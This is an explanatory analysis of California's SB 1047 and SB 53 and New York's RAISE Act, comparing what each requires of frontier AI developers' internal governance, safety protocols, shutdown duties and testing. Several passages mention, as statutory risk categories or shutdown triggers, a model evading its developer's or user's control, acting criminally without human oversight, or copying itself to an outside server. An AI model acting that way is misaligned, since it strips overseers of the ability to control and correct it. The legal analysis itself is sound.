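# What California and New York frontier AI laws require of companies' internal governance

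## The bills, the companies they cover and what a governance clause is

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California and New York enacted the first two in the United States. Both laws concern rare disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack with no human in charge. Most of what they require is paperwork, such as published safety documents, reports on new models, and notices to the state when something goes badly wrong. A few clauses cover what is usually called internal governance, meaning who in the company makes the decisions about dangerous models and who makes sure that staff carry them out.

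Three bills have contained governance clauses: California's SB 1047, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. New York enacted its bill twice, with different wording, so there are four texts to compare.

### From SB 1047 to the amended RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, calling for regulation based more firmly on evidence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the veto led to a state working group on frontier models, whose report recommended regulatory practices, and in 2025 the legislature passed a narrower bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom signed SB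 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

New York was working on its own bill at the same time, inspired by SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act, passed both houses on June 12, 2025, but it didn't reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, as Berman and Oberfield report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). She signed it on December 19. Eight days earlier, as the law firm Skadden notes in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), President Trump had issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

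What Hochul signed was a text that she and the legislature had already agreed to change. New York governors have a tool for this, the chapter amendment, which MultiState describes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor negotiates changes with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, signs the bill as it stands, and relies on their promise to pass the changes afterwards. These can be technical adjustments. Here they were not. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, reported that Hochul had proposed a complete rewrite, that the leaders managed to strengthen her version, and that the result would still largely follow California's language. (Her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, spoke of "certain clarifications".)

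Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced the promised bill, S8828, on January 8, 2026. Section 2 of the bill as introduced repeals the entire RAISE article and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, 2026). According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

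The January print is a safe guide to what New York enacted, although bills can change between introduction and signature. The three sections of the statute that matter most for coverage and governance are in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), *Transparency requirements* (2026) and *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). These online copies, revised on April 3, 2026, have the same wording as the January bill. The April revision of the transparency section was still current on October 24, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026).

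The original RAISE Act appears to have been in force for eight days before New York replaced it, though this is mostly a curiosity. The act was to take effect ninety days after signature, on March 19, 2026, and Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026), an entry in a legal database, carries the original wording with that date. S8828 moved the date to January 1, 2027, but Hochul did not sign S8828 until March 27, 2026.

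Because New York enacted the RAISE Act twice, its name means different things depending on when somebody was writing. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the California and New York bills while Hochul was still deciding, and its comparison describes provisions that New York has since repealed. On the day of signing, the sponsors praised a duty to create "safety and security protocols" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), but the replacement text does not use that term. Morrison Foerster tells clients in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendment left the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That is too generous for internal governance, because the amendment removed the duty to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. It is safest to distinguish the original RAISE Act (the text that Hochul signed in December 2025) from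 the amended RAISE Act (the text that S8828 put in its place).

### Which companies and which disasters

All four texts set their main threshold for training a model at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Training is a very large calculation that sets the model's numerical parameters, called weights. The texts differ in the financial test that accompanies this threshold and in how they define the disaster.

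In the table, fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. Distillation means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

| Text | Computing threshold | Training cost or revenue | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations, or fine-tuning of such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Training cost over $100 million; for fine-tuning, over $10 million | Critical harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a crime with limited human oversight; other harms of comparable gravity |
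| Original RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations, or distillation from such a model | Computing cost over $100 million for the model (over $5 million for a distilled one), and over $100 million in total on the developer's frontier models | Critical harm: death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through one of the same four types of weapon or through a model committing what would be a crime with no meaningful human intervention |
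| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other modifications | For the duties on large developers, revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included | Catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident in which a model gives expert-level help with such a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user |
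| Amended RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

Only a handful of companies meet both conditions in the newer laws, because a firm must train at that scale and take in half a billion dollars a year. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register with New York by January 1, 2027. Buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer, as the National Law Review explains in *New York RAISE Act*.

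The cost test and the revenue test will usually pick out the same firms, but not always. A start-up that has raised a billion dollars might spend $150 million on computing for a single model while it has no revenue yet. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered it in full. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it is a "frontier developer" but not a large one. It must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, but it does not have to publish a framework and so does not have to describe its governance. The newer laws would also cover a big, profitable company that gets past 10^26 operations for only $80 million because computing has become cheaper, while SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would not have covered that model.

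The California Legislature seems to have knowingly accepted the gap for low-revenue firms. In its SB 53 findings, it refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but concedes that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The start-up in the example does not fit this reasoning well because it has low revenue but is not behind the frontier.

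Location excludes few companies from these laws. Both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a model sold nationwide will easily meet that condition. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California.

The two harm terms differ in meaning and use as well as in their numbers. A critical harm is an outcome, such as deaths, injuries or destroyed property, and SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the term to set a standard of conduct. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the original RAISE Act prohibited deploying a model that would create such a risk. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead use catastrophic risk, which is a risk rather than an outcome, mainly to define what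 a company's documents must cover. The company has to explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, but neither law contains a general ban on releasing a model that poses one.

Some misuse falls under one bill's definition of severe harm but not another's. Suppose a criminal group follows a model's step-by-step instructions to bring down a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage. SB 1047's definition of critical harm would cover this because it expressly included a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not, because it covers a cyberattack only if the model itself acts without meaningful human oversight, and people directed this attack throughout. The original RAISE Act would have excluded it for much the same reason. SB 53 does list a model evading the control of its developer or user, which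 neither older definition names.

The newer statutory definition covers a risk only if the harm is large enough and arises from a model doing one of three listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum presents the casualty threshold and the three kinds of conduct as if they were four alternatives, which makes the definition seem broader than it is.

### What internal governance means

Only a few of an AI company's decisions bear on disasters of this size: whether to start a big training run, whether to let its own staff use the finished model, whether to release it, and whether to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Internal governance is the set of arrangements for making and checking those decisions. Someone, perhaps the chief executive or a committee, has the authority to decide. Someone else may be entitled to object, and the objection may stop a release or may only be recorded in the minutes.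 Another person checks that the tests took place and the safeguards work, and may or may not report to the executive whose product is awaiting release. Someone also answers for all of it to the board of directors, which can replace the executives.

Two companies might each find in testing, a week before a planned release, that their model gives real help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen. At one company, the head of safety can hold the release until the engineers have fixed the problem. At the other, the head of safety writes a memo, the chief executive reads it, and the model is released on schedule. A law that covered only testing would treat the two companies the same, because both ran the same tests and could publish the same results.

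SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both use the phrase "internal governance practices", but neither defines it. In each law, these practices are the ninth of ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, and their stated purpose is to ensure that the company carries out the processes in the rest of the framework.

### Prescribing, rule-keeping and describing

A legislature that wants to influence these arrangements can write a clause that does one of three things:

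1. Prescribe a structure. The company must have a certain officer, committee or reporting channel, whether or not it would have chosen one.
2. Require the company to write its own rules and keep them. The company chooses most of the content, but breaking its own rule becomes a breach of the law.
3. Require the company to publish a description of what it does.

The three kinds of clause would differ in how they address, for example, a concern that nobody at a company can stop a release. A clause that prescribes a structure would require the company to appoint an officer with that power. A clause on rule-keeping would require it to write down who has the power and follow what it wrote, but it could lawfully name only the chief executive. Under a clause that requires only a description, the company could publish a statement that no one below the chief executive can stop a release, change its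 practice the following month, and have to publish at most a new description.

From SB 1047 to the amended RAISE Act, the bills seem to move from prescribing practices to requiring disclosure, though this is less clear in the wording of their clauses than in the titles of California's two bills. The first title refers to "safe and secure innovation" and the second to "transparency".

SB 1047 did prescribe a governance measure. It required developers to ensure compliance with their safety and security protocol, "including by designating senior personnel". But it also required them to implement that written protocol, which they could largely devise themselves, and to publish a redacted copy, a disclosure duty that was in the bill from the start.

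The original RAISE Act used a single document, the safety and security protocol, for all three purposes. The act required the protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", among other things. The company had to implement the protocol and publish it with redactions.

SB 53 has no senior-personnel clause, but it requires more than disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so it is bound by the rules it publishes. The California Legislature also kept a requirement for at least one internal structure, a channel through which employees can report dangers anonymously.

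The amended RAISE Act repeats SB 53's four verbs, and the two laws require nearly identical frameworks. Morrison Foerster calls them identical, but New York's must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's must describe only how it "approaches" each one. Unlike California, New York also requires every large developer to give the state the names of "a point of contact" and two backups to receive official inquiries under the act. The act gives the contact no authority inside the company, so the role is much weaker than that of the senior officer in the original text.

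So publication requirements predate SB 53, and the laws that followed SB 1047 still compel companies to act. Whether the laws moved from prescribing governance structures to requiring disclosure depends on which structures were dropped, and on how much the duty to comply with a self-written framework makes up for them. The clearest candidate for a dropped structure is the senior person responsible for compliance.

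## The duty to name a senior person responsible for compliance

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act each required a developer to designate "senior personnel" responsible for compliance. California's clause, in section 22603(a)(4) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the more detailed of the two. It required the developer to designate these people before it began training a covered model (the bill's term for a model above its thresholds).

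### California's clause, phrase by phrase

The clause first required the company to ensure that its safety and security protocol "is implemented as written", which is a strict standard. If the protocol called for a particular test and the engineers ran a different one, the company would not have implemented the protocol as written, even if the substitution was sensible.

The company had to do this "including by designating senior personnel". The word "including" makes the designation a compulsory part of a larger duty. A company would have broken the clause if it designated someone but ignored its protocol and, on the most natural reading, also if it followed its protocol perfectly but designated nobody. The designation did not require a board resolution or a filing with the state.

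Section 22602 of the bill defines fifteen terms, including "model weight" and "person", but not "senior" or "personnel". "Personnel" could mean one individual or several, so a company could have split the job between, for example, a head of security and a head of model testing.

These people were to be responsible for compliance "by employees and contractors working on a covered model", or on derivatives of it that the developer controlled. That would have included an outside firm the developer hired to work on the model. If the developer had published the model's weights online, versions that other people made on their own computers would have fallen outside this duty, because the developer would not have controlled them.

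It is less clear whether the chief executive counts as an "employee". The bill's whistleblower section expressly defines the term to include corporate officers, but that definition applies only within that section. The uncertainty matters because the chief executive is the person best placed to overrule whoever is in charge of compliance.

The clause ends with the words "monitoring and reporting on implementation". Their grammatical connection to the rest of the sentence is unclear, but they presumably describe two more tasks for the senior personnel. The bill did not specify who should receive the reports, so either a monthly email to the chief technology officer or a quarterly presentation to the board would have fitted the wording.

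### New York's shorter clause

The New York State Senate's print of the original RAISE Act lists five items in its definition of a safety and security protocol. The last is "Designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". A document that designated nobody was therefore not a protocol under the act, and a developer with only such a document would have had no protocol to implement.

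Putting the designation inside the document also created a record. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterwards. An investigator looking into an old release could have found out which person or post was responsible at the time. SB 1047 had a similar retention rule, but it did not expressly require the protocol to identify the senior personnel. (It did require the protocol to describe how the developer would meet its obligations, and designating them was one of those obligations.)

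New York's deadline came later than California's because the developer needed the protocol in place before deploying the model, not before training it. Under the original RAISE Act, deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the company had to designate someone before its staff began using the model for ordinary work. But it could have started a very large training run without designating anyone.

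New York's clause also does not specify what the senior personnel must ensure compliance with. It could be the protocol, as in California, or the whole act, since the preceding item in the definition refers to complying with "the requirements of this article". The act prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the first reading, the designated person checks that staff ran the promised tests, while under the second they are also responsible for judging whether the model is safe enough to release. The second reading fits the preceding item slightly better, but the text does not settle the question.

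The first print of the bill published by the New York State Legislature already had the same nine words. Much like SB 1047, it also required the protocol to state its requirements specifically enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The final print omitted that requirement but kept the designated person, who would have been responsible for compliance with a protocol that could be much vaguer.

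### Rank, independence and power

Neither clause set a minimum rank or required the designated person to be independent of the teams that build and sell the product. A vice-president would presumably have counted as senior and a new graduate would not, but there are many posts in between. The executive in charge of launching a model could also have been the designated person, and would then have had to check her own team's work while wanting to release it.

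Lack of access to the board is another gap, and a slightly odd one in SB 1047. The bill required companies to share violations that employees reported through the anonymous channel, at least once a quarter, with officers and directors whom the reports did not implicate. It gave no similar route to the directors to the senior personnel whose job was to report on the protocol.

The most important omission is the power to stop a release. This power is arguably implied, because nobody can ensure compliance without some means of preventing a breach, and a person without such means has been designated in name only. SB 1047's audit clause offers some support for this argument, since it would have required an outside auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior personnel. The opposing argument is that "responsible for" often just means "answerable for", and that a person with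 no veto can do the tasks SB 1047 lists, which are monitoring and reporting.

The second argument seems stronger. The drafters of SB 1047 could have added a veto in a few words. They required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to describe when they would do so, but did not give the decision to the senior personnel. The case for an implied power is even weaker in New York, because the original RAISE Act had no audit clause. No court is likely to decide the point, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and New York replaced the RAISE Act's original text.

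Designation did not make the senior person personally liable. Both texts placed the duties, and the civil penalties for breaching them, on the developer. The original RAISE Act preserved a company's right to argue that "another person" was responsible for a harm or violation. A company might have tried to use this provision to blame its own compliance head, but the provision does not mention the designated personnel, and a company would normally have trouble avoiding responsibility for what its senior staff do.

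The public would not necessarily have learned who these people were. New York came closer to making their names public, because the developer had to publish the document that contained the designation. But the developer could have designated a job title instead of a person, or redacted a name where necessary to protect an employee's privacy. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have requested a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

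### The signed compliance statement

SB 1047 also required the developer to send California's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer, for as long as a model stayed in commercial or public use. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release. Each statement had to assess the critical harms that the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if the developer complied with it. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including what materials the officer had reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and how to contact any third parties the officer had relied on.

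The designated person had to get staff to comply, starting before a model was trained. The signer had to check compliance once a year and vouch for it. Only the signer had to consider whether the protocol was good enough, and only the signer had to hold a minimum rank. One executive could have done both jobs, but she would then have been vouching for her own supervision. The signature came after a model's first release, so it could not have delayed that release, but an officer who knows she must sign in a month may well read the test results more carefully. The original RAISE Act did not require such a signed statement.

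### The later laws and New York's contact person

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires companies to designate senior personnel. The provisions from the definitions through registration in the New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the word "personnel" only once, to refer to the state employees who may read companies' confidential reports. Both laws require a large developer's framework to cover "internal governance practices", but the company can decide whether these include a senior compliance officer.

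A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which must name a point of contact and two backups. The New York State Senate's copy of the registration section doesn't require the point of contact to be an officer, or even an employee, so an outside lawyer might qualify. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. The state will publish a list of registered developers without their contacts.

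The statute therefore requires developers to name a contact in the filing, but not an officer. The state office that runs the register could presumably also request the name of a responsible executive, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". According to the National Law Review, whoever files must already confirm that they have authority to act for the developer, but this does not establish that they have authority over a model.

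Companies may appoint somebody anyway. The National Law Review advises them to "assign an owner to each commitment" in their frameworks and to keep evidence of how safety assessments influenced decisions. It also suggests having backup staff for incident reports, which in New York are generally due within 72 hours. A company that took this sensible advice might end up with someone much like the senior person in the older texts, but it could abolish the post at any time unless its framework committed it to keeping one.

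### A compliance head who cannot delay a launch

Suppose a company has promised, in its protocol or framework, to run five tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. The company appoints an experienced lawyer as head of compliance. She can inspect anything and report to the chief executive, but she cannot delay a release. Four days before a release, she finds the engineers have run only three of the tests and reports this in writing. The chief executive acknowledges her report but releases the model on schedule.

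None of the four texts clearly prohibits her appointment on these terms, but the launch would breach all of them because the company did not do what it had written down.

Under SB 1047, the compliance head could probably have counted as senior personnel, since she monitored the protocol and reported on it. Her lack of power might still have hurt the company, because an auditor could have criticized it. A court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care could also have considered how faithfully the company followed its protocol, and whether the protocol was worse "in quality and implementation" than those of developers with comparably powerful models. The company would have compared poorly if compliance heads at rival companies could hold a release. The bill would also have protected her from retaliation if she had taken her report to the Attorney General.

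The original RAISE Act would have been easier to satisfy, because it required only that a company's protocol designate a senior person responsible for compliance. It did not provide for an auditor who could question that person's powers, list factors that could lead to a comparison with rival companies, or include its own whistleblower protection.

SB 53 does not require a company to appoint a senior person responsible for compliance. The company must describe its governance, and it can truthfully write that the head of compliance advises and the chief executive decides. The same is true of the amended RAISE Act, although its requirement to describe "in detail" how the company handles governance would make it harder to omit that the head of compliance cannot delay a launch. Under either law, a regulator might argue that the practices are supposed to "ensure implementation" of the framework,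 and that someone the chief executive can ignore cannot ensure this. But neither law prescribes what the practices must be. If the framework gave the head of compliance the power to delay a release, however, overruling that person would itself be a breach.

If the engineers run all five tests and she finds the results alarming, but the company has no written rule about what results are too dangerous, she has no broken promise to report. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would still have prohibited the company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and on the broad reading of New York's nine words, she would have been partly accountable for judging whether it did. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such prohibition, so her objection would have legal weight only if the company had written a rule for that decision.

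## The written safety protocol and the decisions it had to describe

The senior personnel had to enforce the safety and security protocol. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had the company write the protocol but listed subjects it had to cover.

Section 22603(a)(3) of California's SB 1047 lists nine items for the written safety protocol, (A) to (I). The original RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, lists five, including the designation of senior personnel. The table puts the other four next to the California items they most resemble. In SB 1047, a derivative is a copy of a covered model, altered or not. A post-training modification is anything that changes a trained model's abilities, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools or removing its safeguards.

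| Item | What SB 1047's protocol had to do | Nearest item in the original RAISE Act's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Specify protections and procedures that, if successful, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care | Describe reasonable protections and procedures that, if successful, would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm |
| (B) | State its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to check easily whether the developer had followed them | None |
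| (C) | Identify a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Describe in detail how the developer tests whether the model poses such a risk |
| (D) | Describe how the tests assess the risks of post-training modifications | Describe how the tests cover misuse, modification, extra computing power, combination with other software, and escape from the control of the developer or user |
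| (E) | Describe how the tests address the possibility that the model could help modify models or create another covered model in a dangerous way | Describe how the tests cover use of the model to create another frontier model in a dangerous way |
| (F) | Describe how the developer will fulfill its obligations under the bill | "Enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the act |
| (G) | Describe how the developer intends to implement the required safeguards | Describe reasonable cybersecurity protections |
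| (H) | Describe the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown | None |
| (I) | Describe the procedure for changing the protocol | None |

SB 1047's definition of a protocol also required the document to state that compliance was a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it. A company could not have presented its protocol as a set of aspirations. New York's definition had no such requirement.

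### Rules that a third party can check

Item (B) applied to every requirement in the document. A promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks before release" would have failed it, because nobody can tell whether a company has kept that promise. A requirement that twenty biologists each spend forty hours trying to obtain dangerous instructions, and that the head of testing sign the results, would probably have passed.

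Likewise, if a protocol gave a committee the power to approve releases, an outsider had to be able to find out whether the committee had approved a particular one. But (B) only affected how a company wrote its rules, and none of the nine items expressly required a rule on who approves a release. The closest was (F), which required the developer to explain how it would fulfill obligations that included the ban on dangerous releases. That is hard to explain without describing how the company decides whether to release a model. Still, a sentence saying that the chief executive decides after reading the test results might have been enough.

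### Tests without a passing score

The final version of (C) required a testing procedure but no passing score. An earlier draft, included in the California Legislature's June 2024 committee analysis, was stricter. It required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" sufficient to give reasonable assurance that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. A company would have had to commit, before training, to what counted as a safe result, whereas the final bill would have let it decide after running the tests.

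The procedure also had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". A model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen but refuse to do so, so it can look dangerous or harmless depending on whether the testers leave the refusals in place. Item (D) limited how far a company could rely on those refusals by requiring it to describe how its tests assessed the risks of someone removing them. For a company that publishes its model's weights, this would have been the more important test, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards.

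New York's testing item was broader in some respects. It expressly included the model being run with more computing power and evading human control, neither of which SB 1047's list mentions.

### Shutting a model down

A full shutdown under SB 1047 meant stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model and all its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Before it began training, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It also had to describe "in detail" the conditions under which it would carry one out, but the bill did not list any.

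The company could have chosen a technical trigger, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, or a procedural one, such as a vote of the board. Its choice would then have had legal force. Because the company had to implement its protocol as written, ignoring its own trigger would have been a breach of the law. (When it did shut a model down, it had to consider whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model.)

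The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of the shutdown duty. According to the June analysis, it argued that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and be responsible for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing weights. The committee's amendments let developers put the capability in the hardware instead and excluded derivatives outside their control. The final bill also limited the duty to covered models the developer controlled. This addressed most of the objection, but it meant that a full shutdown could not stop copies of a published model running on other people's computers.

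The original RAISE Act did not require a shutdown capability or a description of when the company would use one.

### Changing the protocol

A safety protocol does not really bind a company that can change it at will. SB 1047 addressed this mostly by requiring the company to describe in detail its procedure for amending the protocol. The company also had to review the protocol every year and, if it made a material change, publish an updated, redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed only ten business days for sending the state an updated copy.

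The bill did not require a waiting period, a board vote or the state's consent before a company changed its protocol. If a company's procedure allowed the chief executive to amend the protocol by email, she could have relaxed a testing rule on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and published the change a month later. The public might have known beforehand that she had this power, unless the company had grounds for redacting it.

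The original RAISE Act also required the company to review its protocol annually and publish material changes. It set no fixed deadline for publication and did not require the company to describe how it made those changes.

### Reasonable care and the ban on dangerous releases

Reasonable care, the standard courts use in negligence cases, is roughly the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances. It already applied generally to AI companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft of SB 1047, begins its account of existing liability law with California's rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". People can normally bring a negligence claim only after an injury, whereas SB 1047's duties would have started before training.

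Item (A) required the protocol to set out protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A protocol that promised only one trivial test would have failed (A) even if the company ran the test perfectly.

Section 22606(b) then listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

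1. the quality of its protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. how the protocol compared, in quality and implementation, with those of developers of comparably powerful models;
4. the quality and rigor of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A company could not have defended itself merely by showing that it had followed its protocol, because the protocol might have been poor. A breach of the protocol would have been evidence of a lack of reasonable care, but not proof. Failing to implement the protocol as written would itself have been a violation.

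When companies write their own rules, the company with the fewest rules has the fewest to break. SB 1047 would have reduced this problem. A thin protocol would have been easier to follow, but it would have counted against the company on quality and in comparison with its rivals. The comparison could also have raised standards over time, since a court could have used each company's published protocol to see what its competitors could have done. The comparison would have achieved much less if every company had written a thin protocol.

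The June draft had a similar list, but only for use in model jury instructions, which a proposed state agency would write and California's Judicial Council could decline to adopt. Moving the list into the statute made the protocol much more important in a lawsuit.

Section 22603(c) separately prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The wording in an earlier draft was only that developers "refrain" from such releases, which arguably required them just to try their best, according to the June analysis. The committee replaced it with "shall not". It also removed a clause directing developers to refrain from *training* a model if an unreasonable risk remained, so the final bill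 had no equivalent ban on training.

The ban does not mention care, so a company that took every sensible precaution but misjudged the risk might have broken it. However, a court could have decided that a risk nobody could have detected was not "unreasonable". The four considerations formally applied only to the duties of reasonable care, but the same evidence would surely have come up in an argument about the ban.

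The original RAISE Act barred a large developer from any deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm and required it to implement appropriate safeguards. But the act did not impose a general duty of reasonable care or explain how the quality of a protocol should affect a court's judgment. Its definition of critical harm did borrow from negligence law. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm.

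### A release decision under both protocols

A hypothetical company tests for biological risk by giving forty biology graduates a planning exercise about growing a dangerous virus. Half of them use the new model. If the model raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, the protocol forbids release until the company adds safeguards and repeats the exercise. A committee of three executives then votes on the release. In the first exercise, the model raises the success rate by 25 points.

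SB 1047 required the company to have a written testing procedure before training. The company chose the exercise, the 10-point limit and the committee, but once it had written these choices down, it had to follow them. It also had to record the tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them.

The law next required the company to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A 25-point increase suggests that it was. This finding did not prohibit release, because safeguards might reduce the remaining risk to a reasonable level. The company had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model, but it could choose the methods. After the company installs a filter that blocks questions about growing viruses, it repeats the exercise and finds an increase of 5 points.

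During the second exercise, however, one graduate finds that the filter misses questions written in Portuguese. The protocol has no rule about this. The committee votes two to one for release, which the protocol allows. SB 1047 did not require a unanimous vote or a committee member from outside the product team.

The company followed its protocol exactly but may still have broken the law. If the gap in the filter left an unreasonable risk, the ban prohibited the release. The Attorney General could also have argued that a careful company would have had a rule for safeguards that fail during testing, especially if its rivals had one. The company would have pointed to its two rounds of tests and its low final score.

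If the committee had voted no, the company could have kept training and evaluating the model, but its staff could not have used it for ordinary work while an unreasonable risk remained. The company would have had to shut the model down only if its own shutdown conditions covered the situation.

Under the original RAISE Act, the company could have written the protocol after training the model. The act did not separately require an assessment of the model's capabilities, so the company had to run the exercise only because it had to implement the protocol. The company again had to keep records, but the choice of safeguards and the vote were still up to it. The gap in the filter would have been harder to treat as outside the rules, because New York's protocol had to describe in detail how the company tested whether people could misuse the model. As in California, the committee could not lawfully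 approve the release if it would create an unreasonable risk.

The two texts would have differed more if the executives had responded to the first result by raising the limit from 10 points to 30. California's text would have required them to follow the amendment procedure in their protocol and publish the change within 30 days, while New York's would have let them make the change however they liked. Neither text prohibited the change itself, but releasing the model without safeguards would probably have violated both bans.

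### Whether anyone knew what a sufficient protocol was

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that companies could not comply because nobody knew what compliance would involve. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". The draft at the time required developers to incorporate industry best practices and applicable standards. A coalition of opponents objected, in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, that it was unclear which practices and which standards bodies would count. The coalition wanted California to wait until the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, had finished its work on safety standards.

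Senator Wiener did not really dispute the premise. According to the committee, he deliberately left the definition open because the field was changing and not all the appropriate guidelines could be specified yet. The committee had some sympathy with the critics. It noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence), but that the draft used it in so many places that the bill was arguably hard to interpret.

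The later amendments made the bill less demanding. Developers had only to "consider" the guidance rather than implement all of it. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* shows that "reasonable assurance" was changed to "reasonable care". THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes reasonable care as a well-established common law standard. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic and were enough to win the company's cautious support.

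Reasonable care is a familiar standard, which is a good answer to part of the objection. A judge does not need to know the best test for biological risk to see that a company skipped the test it had promised, or ignored an alarming result. The largest companies also had some idea of what to write. The Senate Judiciary Committee points out that seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in 2023 to carry out internal and external security testing before release.

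But a familiar standard doesn't tell a company how much testing is enough. Courts can judge a careless driver because everyone knows roughly how careful drivers behave, but there was no comparable experience with frontier models in 2024. A company could have written a sensible protocol in good faith and still not known whether a court would find it adequate. SB 1047's list of the four considerations reduced this uncertainty but could not remove it.

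The objection resurfaced in New York, where industry advocates including the AI Alliance Association argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The original RAISE Act did not require them to, because it counted harm inflicted by another person only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. A sponsor defended the required safety plan in a statement published by the New York State Senate, calling it the kind of "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" that people would expect of any company working on a potentially dangerous product. That is a fair reason to require a plan, but the act gave companies less guidance than SB 1047 on how good the plan had to be. It required "appropriate" safeguards and prohibited "unreasonable" risk without defining either word or listing what a court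 should consider.

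## The published framework and its clause on internal governance

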